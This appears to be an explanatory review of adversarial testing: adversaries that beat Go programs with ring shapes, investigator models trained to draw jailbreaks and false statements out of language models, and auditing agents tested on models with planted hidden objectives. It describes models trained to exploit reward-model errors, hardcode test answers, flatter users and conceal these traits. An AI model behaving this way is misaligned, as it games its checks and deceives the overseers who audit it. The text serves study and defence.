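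To find out whether other superhuman programs shared the weakness, Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary against two of them without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). These rates are low, but a beginner would normally win none. In an online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers estimated that a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's best human would rank in the top 250.

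The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Wu tested the weakness more directly by giving circular positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. The flaw therefore seems much more widespread than the win rates suggest, while the adversary's way of setting up such positions transfers poorly.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the same server, a version of KataGo that somebody else ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine later beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other people have since used the strategy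 against several top programs.

Pelrine used the explanation to choose moves in new games, and the programs made the predicted mistake. This is a much stronger check than asking an expert whether the explanation sounds right. If the adversary had relied on an exact sequence of moves or a meaningless pattern of stones, a person probably could not have reproduced its success. However, the games do not show what happens inside the network.

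Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that were almost identical except that a ring of stones was closed in one and open in the other. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone, which left the best moves and the safety of every group the same, but KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The network's internal activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels (each a set of values, one for each point on the board) differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on circular positions. When the ring was broken in both positions, moving a stone had no such effect.

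This links the channels to rings but does not show that the channels cause the misjudgement, because the researchers did not alter them to see whether KataGo's evaluation improved. They note that the cause may lie in earlier layers, since other measures of the network's activity began to diverge at around layer 21.

### Why rings might cause the mistake

Wu hypothesises that KataGo counts some liberties more than once. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so a count of liberties has to pass from stone to stone over many layers. Suppose three stones in a row have one liberty each. The count is 1 at the first stone, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. If the stones form a ring, the count returns to where it started and the network adds the same liberties again. After two laps, a ring with three liberties appears to have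 six, so KataGo would evaluate it as safe when it was close to capture.

A method that avoided this would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so training would rarely favor the more complicated method.

Somebody objected that KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring. In many positions, its evaluation became correct when Wu broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. These edits are good evidence that the ring matters, but they do not show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation but said there was no direct confirmation.

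The researchers also considered KataGo's training as a cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent that misjudges the same positions, so it may never have to defend a ring against a skilled attack.

### Repairing KataGo and attacking it again

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games to start from circular positions, many taken from the adversary's games. Wu also added contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the old adversary won only 5.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games against KataGo with search.

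Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, using about half as much computing power as its original training. It then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000, although the second figure comes from only 40 games. Anyone who had tested the repair with only the old adversary would have concluded that it had worked. The retrained adversary still captured rings, but built them at the side of the board instead of in a corner. Against the original KataGo, its win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3 to 55.8 per cent, so it had partly specialised in weaknesses the repair had missed.

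Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which had been running for more than a year. For the second, they trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued alternating for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. If the flaw came from passing information between neighbouring points, this program might not have it.

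They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | How the adversary wins | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
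| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, many stones under threat | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. The research institute FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board* that the 65 per cent in the first row fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it used at least 16 visits, but the next adversary found another variation on the ring. Humans see only subtle differences between these variations and find them all about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo seems to have learned particular kinds of ring rather than the general idea.

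The "gift" is the only attack in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with this rule and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the second adversary, before it had learned to attack rings, because an adversary that already attacks rings may keep doing so and miss other faults. But another adversary, trained from the same early version against KataGo after the nine rounds, did learn to attack rings. This suggests that rings are a prominent weakness and that inheriting the strategy is not the only reason the later adversaries found them. Wu cautioned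 in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board* against reading much into the particular kind of ring that one adversary uses.

The vision transformer reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but it still lost to rings. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, and they consider training by self-play a likely one. KataGo's own network may still count liberties twice, since two kinds of network could make the same mistake for different reasons. But passing counts between neighbouring points cannot fully explain why Go programs misjudge rings. A much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

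In a more recent interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu puts more emphasis on rules of thumb that usually work. For example, an eye is generally false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule fails for some rings, such as the two-headed dragon, a shape in which two eyes that look false keep the whole group alive. People can also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand it quickly once somebody explains it.

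Wu says that the added training examples have taught KataGo to judge correctly the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But a large enough ring combined with an unusual fight can still mislead it, and Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved. The KataGo project has since released a transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results for circular groups. Given what happened to the earlier vision transformer, the new design alone is little reason to expect that the flaw is gone. Testing for it properly would require training a new adversary against the new network.

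## Language models trained to draw out a chosen behaviour

KataGo's adversary was trained only to win, and people then had to work out what its wins depended on. Researchers who study a language model, by contrast, often start with a particular behaviour, such as repeating a popular myth or encouraging self-harm, and want to know which prompts produce it. They can train a second language model, called an investigator model, to write those prompts. A person or a program then has to judge whether the resulting text shows the behaviour, whereas in Go the rules determine who won.

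### Working backwards from the response

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues describe one such method in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. For any prompt x, the target gives each possible response y a probability p(y | x). The investigator has to work in the other direction, starting from a response and sampling prompts that are likely to have led to it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each prompt:

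p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

Here p(y | x) is how reliably the prompt produces the response, and p(x) is how likely the prompt was to begin with. The denominator p(y) is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Li and colleagues take p(x) from the target itself, because a language model can assign a probability to any text, and it assigns a very low one to gibberish.

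Suppose an ordinary question has a probability p(x) of 0.009 and produces the response 1 per cent of the time, while a contrived instruction has a p(x) of 0.0001 and produces it 90 per cent of the time. (Real prompts have far smaller probabilities.) Both products are 0.00009, so sampling by Bayes' rule would return the two prompts equally often. A search for the most reliable prompt would return only the contrived instruction, and its user would not learn that an ordinary question can also produce the response.

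Li and colleagues train the investigator to maximise:

E[ log p(y | x) ] + β₁ · H + β₂ · E[ log p(x) ]

E is an average over the investigator's prompts, and H is their entropy, a measure of how varied they are. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator samples prompts exactly according to Bayes' rule. In their first experiment, however, the researchers set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. An investigator that perfectly maximised the objective with these values would choose the contrived instruction about 850 times as often as the ordinary question. What users learn about the target therefore depends heavily on β₁ and β₂, which are unrelated to it.

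### Three stages of training

Getting a model's response to a prompt is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. Li and colleagues therefore ran about 110,000 prompts from real conversations through their target model, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from the response. The investigator wrote prompts on the right topic, but they seldom produced the exact response. In a test on 574 harmful sentences, its prompts made the target reproduce the sentence word for word in 2.6 per cent of cases.

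The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for the same response, and the researchers compare them in pairs. The better prompt, x_w, is the one that makes the target more likely to give the response, and the worse one is x_l. Training maximises:

log σ( β · [ log p_θ(x_w | y) / p_ref(x_w | y) − log p_θ(x_l | y) / p_ref(x_l | y) ] )

Here p_θ is the investigator being trained, and p_ref is a copy of it from before the update. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the investigator may move from the copy. The expression increases when the investigator becomes more likely to write the better prompt and less likely to write the worse one. After this stage, the investigator succeeded on 98.8 per cent of the harmful sentences.

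Some investigators trained this way mostly prompted the target to repeat the desired text. This shortcut earns a high reward but shows little except that the target copies text on request.

Li and colleagues' third stage therefore penalises prompts that earlier rounds have already found. They call it Frank-Wolfe, after the optimisation algorithm it is based on. Each new round starts again from the reverse model and uses the reward:

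log p(y | x) − λ · log p_prev(x | y)

The second term uses the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would write the same prompt. With λ at 0.5, a prompt that works 90 per cent of the time and had a probability of 0.1 in earlier rounds scores about 1.0, while one that works 50 per cent of the time but had a probability of one in a million scores about 6.2. The final investigator is a mixture of the investigators from all the rounds.

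On passages of ordinary web text, the penalty raised the entropy of the prompts from 0.40 to 1.43, and the best prompts became slightly more effective. Some supplied background facts, and others began a text that the target would naturally continue. On the harmful sentences, entropy rose even more, from 0.11 to 3.42, but the published examples from the later rounds are still reworded requests to reproduce the text. The more varied prompts therefore did not necessarily work for a different reason.

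### What the success rates measure

The method is best known for a 100 per cent success rate on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. For each request, Li and colleagues sampled 25 prompts and kept the one that ranked best by the target's probabilities. They then used a grader based on GPT-4 to judge the target's response, and they acknowledge that this grader produces some false positives.

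They also report an 85 per cent success rate at eliciting false statements on 3,600 items based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Because many different responses can support the same misconception, they trained one model to write a suitable response and another to find a prompt for it. An item counted as a success if any of the 25 prompts worked. If each prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 7 per cent would be enough to reach 85 per cent overall. The reverse model had already scored 81.7 per cent, so the two later stages added little.

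The target, a Llama model, also verified these responses during training, so the investigator could benefit from any systematic misreading of them. One published success used a prompt written like a scene from a vampire story. The target continued the scene, and this counted as support for the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The continuation seems more like fiction than a factual error.

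The investigator's training data also affected what it found. The real conversations used in the first stage may include attacks that people had tried on chatbots. When Li and colleagues replaced these conversations with synthetic ones, the investigator still succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against Llama-3.1 8B, but the success rate of its prompts against another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell from 26 per cent to zero. Someone who had used only the investigator trained on synthetic conversations might have concluded that Claude resisted this kind of prompt.

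### A reward for behaviours that almost never appear

An investigator can learn only if some of its prompts receive more reward than others. Suppose each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and a training step tries 64 prompts once each. About 99.4 per cent of steps will contain no success. In those steps every prompt receives zero reward, so the training algorithm cannot favour one over another.

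In June 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced a way around this, the propensity bound (PRBO). A profile of the lab on *3b1b Talent*, part of the website of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written criterion. Transluce used it to train investigators against open-weight models including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The investigators found, for example, ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

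Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, describe a reward calculated from the responses of a proposal model, a modified version of the target that shows the behaviour much more readily. The calculation then corrects for how likely the original target would have been to give the same responses.

The simplest case has a proposal model q that produces only responses showing the behaviour. If p is the original target, its probability of showing the behaviour in response to prompt x satisfies:

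log P(behaviour | x) ≥ E_q[ log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) ]

This holds because the average of p/q over the proposal's responses is at most the true probability, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Suppose two of the target's responses show the behaviour, with probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002, so the true rate is 0.001. A proposal that gives each response half the time yields a bound of 0.0008. If it gives them 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the bound is exactly 0.001, and if it gives only the rarer response, the bound is 0.0002.

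The training reward also adds the judge's score for each response, so a response that partly shows the behaviour receives some reward. A prompt that makes the relevant responses ten times as likely receives a higher reward, even if the target would still almost never give such a response.

A high bound means the target shows the behaviour in response to this prompt at least that often, provided the judge is right. A low bound doesn't mean the behaviour is rare, because the proposal may have missed its most common forms. The bound also applies only to the prompts tested. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann acknowledges that these methods don't show how likely such situations are in real use.

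Researchers estimate the bound from a limited number of responses, so an estimate can still be too high. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with provably sound lower bounds for a given prompt. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability itself by weighting each of the proposal's responses by p/q. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2, a small older model, 95 per cent of the estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value. But if the proposal rarely gives the responses that account for much of the true probability, most estimates will be too low. The tests that could be checked most reliably also involved simple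 events, such as whether particular tokens appeared, not behaviours that need a judge.

Burzyński and colleagues had mixed results when they used the propensity bound to train new investigators with a different proposal model from Transluce's. They first trained each investigator to elicit one kind of dangerous instructions about chemicals or drugs. In 11 of 12 combinations of behaviour and target, the average success rate rounded to zero. They then trained each investigator on eight behaviours together and tested it on 39 others. It succeeded on 60 per cent of attempts with one target and 63 per cent with the other. Without the bound, the rates were 7 and 56 per cent.

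The failed investigators often refused to write the prompts, because their developers had trained them to avoid harmful requests. Readers could easily mistake this limitation of the explainer for a strength of the target. Even without the refusals, only one of three investigators succeeded at all in a follow-up experiment on one behaviour.

### Rewarding novelty

The propensity bound rewards prompts for getting closer to a success. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, instead reward the investigator for trying something new, which keeps it exploring before it has had any success. Their method needs only the target's text output. It maximises:

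audit reward + λ_I · novelty − λ_KL · drift

The audit reward depends on whether the response shows the behaviour. The drift term keeps the investigator close to the language model it started as. The novelty term gives more reward for tokens (words or parts of words) unlike those the investigator used earlier in training. Trained with this reward, even GPT-2 found prompts that drew unwanted output from Llama-3-8B, a far larger model.

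Novelty here refers to the investigator's wording. Many unusual prompts can trigger the same fault in the target, and finding a new fault doesn't always require unusual wording. The Frank-Wolfe penalty also compares only prompts, although it considers whole prompts and the response they were meant to produce. An investigator that searched for variety in the target would need a bonus for new kinds of response, and someone would have to define what makes two responses different in kind.

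Zheng and colleagues reward the investigator for toxic output from the target only if the prompt is not toxic, so the investigator can't just supply toxic text for the target to repeat. But the investigator can still write an innocent-looking half-sentence that has few endings other than an accusation.

### What a successful prompt is evidence for

When a prompt draws out the behaviour, people may conclude that the behaviour can occur, that it occurs in ordinary use, or that the prompt shows why it occurs, but these claims need different evidence.

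One genuine response is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue from Transluce, provides such evidence for over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. The team sampled many more responses for each pattern to estimate how often the behaviour appeared, and the rates ranged from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

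A search keeps the prompts that happened to work, so researchers need fresh samples to measure their success rates. If 1,000 prompts each have a true success rate of 5 per cent and a researcher tries each one ten times, the best-scoring prompt will probably succeed about four times. Its apparent rate of 40 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent with new samples.

A search can also change how the target generates its replies. *BLOOM-WILT*, a method from 2026, shifts the target's choice of each token towards the behaviour while ruling out tokens to which the unmodified target gives very low probability. For one small Qwen model, it raised a judge's average rating for encouraging self-harm from 51 to 100 per cent of the maximum. The transcripts are plausible examples of what the model could write, but the 100 per cent does not measure how often the unmodified model would encourage self-harm.

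How often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use depends on both the target and its users. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour half the time but makes up only one in 10 billion messages, while another produces it once in 10,000 responses but makes up 1 per cent of messages. The second prompt causes 20,000 times as many incidents, but rewarding an investigator for success would favour the first. The p(x) in Bayes' rule doesn't correct for this, because it is the probability a language model assigns to the text, not how often people send it.

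*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the probability of a behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs. It notes that plain sampling can estimate this probability if the behaviour is common enough. A developer with a million representative conversations can count behaviours that occur much more often than once in a million, although a judge still has to recognise them.

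Without such data, researchers can at least search for prompts that people might plausibly write. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user questions instead of single optimised prompts. A category is more likely to turn up in real use, but researchers still have to measure how often it does. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic advises caution about frequency estimates from its own searches, because it deliberately looked for interesting failures and often adapted scenario details to particular models.

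Evidence about why a behaviour occurs is the weakest. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model sometimes answers an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian, and they say they don't yet know why. The cause could be the topic, the layout of the prompt or a single phrase. Finding out requires changing one at a time and rerunning the target, as with a counterfactual. Schwettmann describes early work at Transluce that does this with features of the investigators' prompts. An auditing agent with tools could also run such tests itself.

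*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) goes beyond single prompts by searching for combinations of prompt attributes that reliably produce a described failure. Such a combination is a better hypothesis about the cause than one successful prompt, but the search selected it for its success, so it still needs testing on new prompts. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues instead started with possible causes, varying 12 features of a model's situation across 11 test environments and 23 language models and measuring how much each feature changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. They also took steps to avoid circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose an effect and to confirm it. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing a goal, and six were not. The two groups contributed about equally to the behaviour.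 An investigator that happened to find a prompt with a strategic feature could have suggested a much simpler explanation.

### When the judge supplies the reward

All three claims depend on the judge recognising the behaviour correctly, and for rare behaviours even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of its hits. Suppose one in 10,000 prompts produces the behaviour, and the judge recognises every true case but has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 prompts, it will report about 101 hits, of which about 100 are false, although it is right about 99 per cent of the prompts.

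If these prompts are an investigator's training data, about 99 per cent of its reward comes from the judge's mistakes. When the mistakes share a feature, such as a phrase the judge misreads, training will make that feature more frequent. More training can then raise the success rate while the proportion of true hits falls.

Taking the best of many attempts also makes a false report of success more likely. If a judge has a 1 per cent false-positive rate and its errors are independent, then with 25 responses per behaviour it would report at least one success for 22 per cent of behaviours that the target never showed.

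Searches find such errors in practice. An early judge for *WeirdChat* counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, and the automated search exploited this. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a red-teaming judge credited successes that had not occurred.

The tests that developers use to approve a judge can also overstate its accuracy. For the code-quality judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agreement fell from 80 per cent on the tuning set to 51.9 per cent on the full set. A model calibrated on human labels had supplied 39 of the full set's 54 labels, so the second figure only partly measures agreement with people. If the judge still matched 12 of the 15 human labels, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent. Rating code on a five-point scale also differs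 from deciding whether a behaviour is present, so the drop may not be the same size for judges used with investigators.

Several remedies can reduce these errors:

- **Changing how the judge answers.** Four rounds of rewriting the code judge's instructions brought no lasting improvement. Making it write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent, although the original instructions had already reached 46.3 per cent.
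- **Repairing the rubric.** For *WeirdChat*, people labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the judge's rubric until its verdicts consistently matched theirs. This corrects false hits that the search has already exposed. It is less likely to reveal true cases that the judge missed, because the search had no reason to keep them.
- **Planting impossible cases.** *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends including test cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. For an investigator, developers could give the judge responses that certainly lack the behaviour and count the hits. This detects only the kinds of error that the planted responses happen to trigger.
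- **Using a fixed rule.** Li and colleagues' test with harmful sentences required an exact match, so no judge could misread the response. Few behaviours can be defined so precisely, and the investigator still found the shortcut of asking for a repetition.
- **Adding a second judge.** If its errors were independent and it also had a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would reduce the 100 false hits to about one. If it repeated half of the first judge's mistakes, about 50 would remain. Two language models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes.

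People can also read the hits themselves. In the example with 101 hits, a random sample of 20 would contain at least 19 false ones, so the problem would be obvious within an hour or so. But this check comes after the investigator has finished training on the judge's scores. Checking in advance that the judge is accurate enough takes far more work. To be 95 per cent confident that its false-positive rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to confirm that about 30,000 responses lack the behaviour and find that the judge flagged none of them. Even then, the result would apply only to responses like those in the sample, and an investigator keeps producing new kinds of response as it trains.

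## Auditing agents tested on models with planted behaviours

An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to examine a target model and report suspected problems. Unlike an investigator model, which looks for prompts that produce a behaviour somebody has already named, it is meant for audits of new models, where people often don't know what to look for or whether there is anything to find. Researchers test auditing agents on targets with planted behaviours, because they then know what the agents should find.

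### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of this kind with human auditors. One group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models even where those scores are mistaken. Four other teams tried to discover the objective.

To plant the objective, the researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these errors and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then began to exploit others too. The behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so this is good evidence that the model had acquired the general objective and not just a set of habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit why it behaved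 this way.

After investigating freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded, and all three had found the small part of the training data that describes the errors. The fourth team was the only one without access to the data.

One researcher on the best team found those documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. Anthropic found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, so the team's success may not have depended on reading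 hidden knowledge out of the model.

The text search failed on a more specific question. Given a recipe for a chocolate omelette, it returned other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers confirmed that those features caused the model to add the chocolate by switching them on and off.

### Agents that repeat the game

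A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, whereas an agent can start afresh every time. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an auditing agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data solved the same game in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

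If single runs succeeded independently, ten of them would include at least one correct answer about 75 per cent of the time. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer has to pick out the correct one from the wrong ones, so combining the runs well is a separate problem.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes a test for a behaviour that researchers describe to it, and its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a target model, looking for concerning behaviour. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many other transcripts that a person had to review.

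The researchers developed the first agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rates may be too high, although they took steps to limit this. The game also has only one model with one hidden objective, so an agent that does well on it could still be bad at finding other faults.

### The 56 targets of AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test by planting 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, inventing citations about AI safety, and presenting hardcoded answers as complete solutions to impossible programming problems.

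The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, a Claude model acted out the behaviour, and they trained the target model on about 6,000 of the resulting conversations, half of which began with ordinary messages. I will call a model trained this way a transcript target.

For a document target, they instead used 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model with the behaviour, then told the target it was PRISM-4.

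Many targets admitted to the behaviour when asked. Document targets did so on about 51 per cent of test prompts and transcript targets on about 9 per cent. The researchers therefore trained the targets not to confess. One method trained them to imitate conversations in which another model had rewritten any admission. The other, KTO, also used the original admissions as examples to avoid, and it cut the confession rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession give 56 targets.

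A target that doesn't confess may be unaware of its behaviour rather than concealing it. *AuditBench* treats the confessions targets made before they were trained not to confess as a sign that they are aware of their behaviours. This is plausible for document targets, which were trained on descriptions of themselves, but less clear for transcript targets, which rarely confessed even then. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that Llama 3.3 70B reports unreliably on itself, both in its original form and after being given a hidden objective.

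### What the agent does

The auditing agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It is told that the target has a planted behaviour. The agent questions the target, keeps a research log and writes down candidate behaviours until it has generated 25,000 tokens. It then narrows the candidates to at most ten. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares these with the true description and marks the run as a success if any matches.

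Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools. The simplest set offers only chat, and the others add one tool to it. Three of these tools change how the target generates text:

- With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues from there.
- With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
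- With text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation.

Each of the three also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results to the agent.

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. With each of the three scaffolded tools, it succeeded in 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent of runs. The differences among the three tools are small for a test with only 14 behaviours, but the agent did much better with any of them than with chat alone.

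Some tools made the agent worse. Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent that runs test conversations on its own, lowered the success rate to 30.9 per cent. They helped with behaviours that develop over several turns, such as becoming more peppy, but the agent relied on them too much and missed behaviours it would normally have found through chat. Honesty steering lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent. This tool calculates how the target's internal activity differs between an honest and a deceptive reply, and adds that difference to the activity while the target writes.

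### One behaviour, five sets of tools

The agent's success rate varies widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Flattery is easy to find through chat because it appears in nearly every reply. Scepticism about AI regulation is much harder to find when the target expresses it only after somebody mentions a specific law. The table shows how often the agent identified this scepticism in the document target that was trained by imitation not to confess.

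| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 3 |
| Steering towards confession | 5 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 16 |

The sparse autoencoder returned features about AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. But three successes with the tool and none without it is weak evidence that it helped. If the tool made no difference, all three successes would still fall in its runs about one time in nine. The activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, had 14 successes, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

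Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on this target and 11 others, so the tools may do worse on a new one. The target that favours Anthropic's researchers was not among those 12. The agent rarely identified this favouritism through chat, and none of the tools that examine internal activity helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and all 16 on the transcript version, again for targets trained by imitation not to confess. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried similar messages and compared the replies with those that other users received.

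This worked because the target model reproduced part of its training data. The tool found the trigger by recovering traces of the training that planted it, and a fault that arose another way might not leave such traces.

### How the planting affects the result

The agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest targets, which learned the planted behaviour from documents and then learned by imitation not to confess it. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest targets, which learned the behaviour from transcripts and then went through KTO training. Both groups have the same behaviours, so the difference comes from how the researchers trained the targets.

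How a target was trained also affects which tools look useful. Text completion works particularly well on document targets, probably because they learned their behaviour from raw text. Tools that help with the easier targets often reduce success on the hardest ones, where they supply little evidence and distract the agent from asking ordinary questions. Someone who tested only document targets could choose a tool that makes audits of other models worse.

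*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence in medical models with planted biases. The more readily a target model stated its bias, the more often an auditing agent found the bias through prompts (correlation 0.79). A high score on such targets may therefore mainly show that the agent can find biases that models readily state.

### Why good evidence does not always help the agent

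Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on fixed inputs and used a model that had been told the planted behaviour to judge whether the output pointed towards it. Some tools that produced good evidence in this test did little to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One problem is that the agent doesn't use good tools enough. With ordinary user sampling, it typically took 5 to 10 samples and then returned to chat, even when its instructions told it to use the tool frequently. The scaffolded version produces up to 100 samples in one call, which probably accounts for much of its advantage.

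Misleading output is another cause. Honesty steering often made targets report faults they didn't have. The agent detected the difference between steered and unsteered replies and used its limited budget to investigate the false reports.

The agent also has trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. For a target that hardcodes test cases, the sparse autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is a good clue if you already know the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the target's solutions worked only on the visible test cases.

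All three problems depend partly on the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger agent might take more samples, discard false admissions sooner and make better use of an obscure feature. The ranking of tools could therefore change with a newer model as the agent.

### Is the planted behaviour really there?

A model with a planted behaviour is a useful test of an auditor only if the planting worked. Sheshadri and colleagues checked this by generating situations that should bring out each behaviour and having a language model score the replies from 1 to 10. All 56 target models scored above the original Llama model. But a target can score higher on average and still show the behaviour too rarely for an auditor to notice.

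In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 smaller AuditBench targets based on the model Qwen3-14B. Under two criteria fixed in advance, a target had to show the behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed the original model's by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Only seven targets passed. The six that failed included the ones meant to flatter users, promote themselves and favour Russia.

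The main results used Llama targets instead of these, and the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion in the Llama versions. Still, we learn little about an agent when it fails to find a behaviour that the target hardly ever shows. Anyone who uses planted behaviours to grade auditors should first run a check like this on every target.

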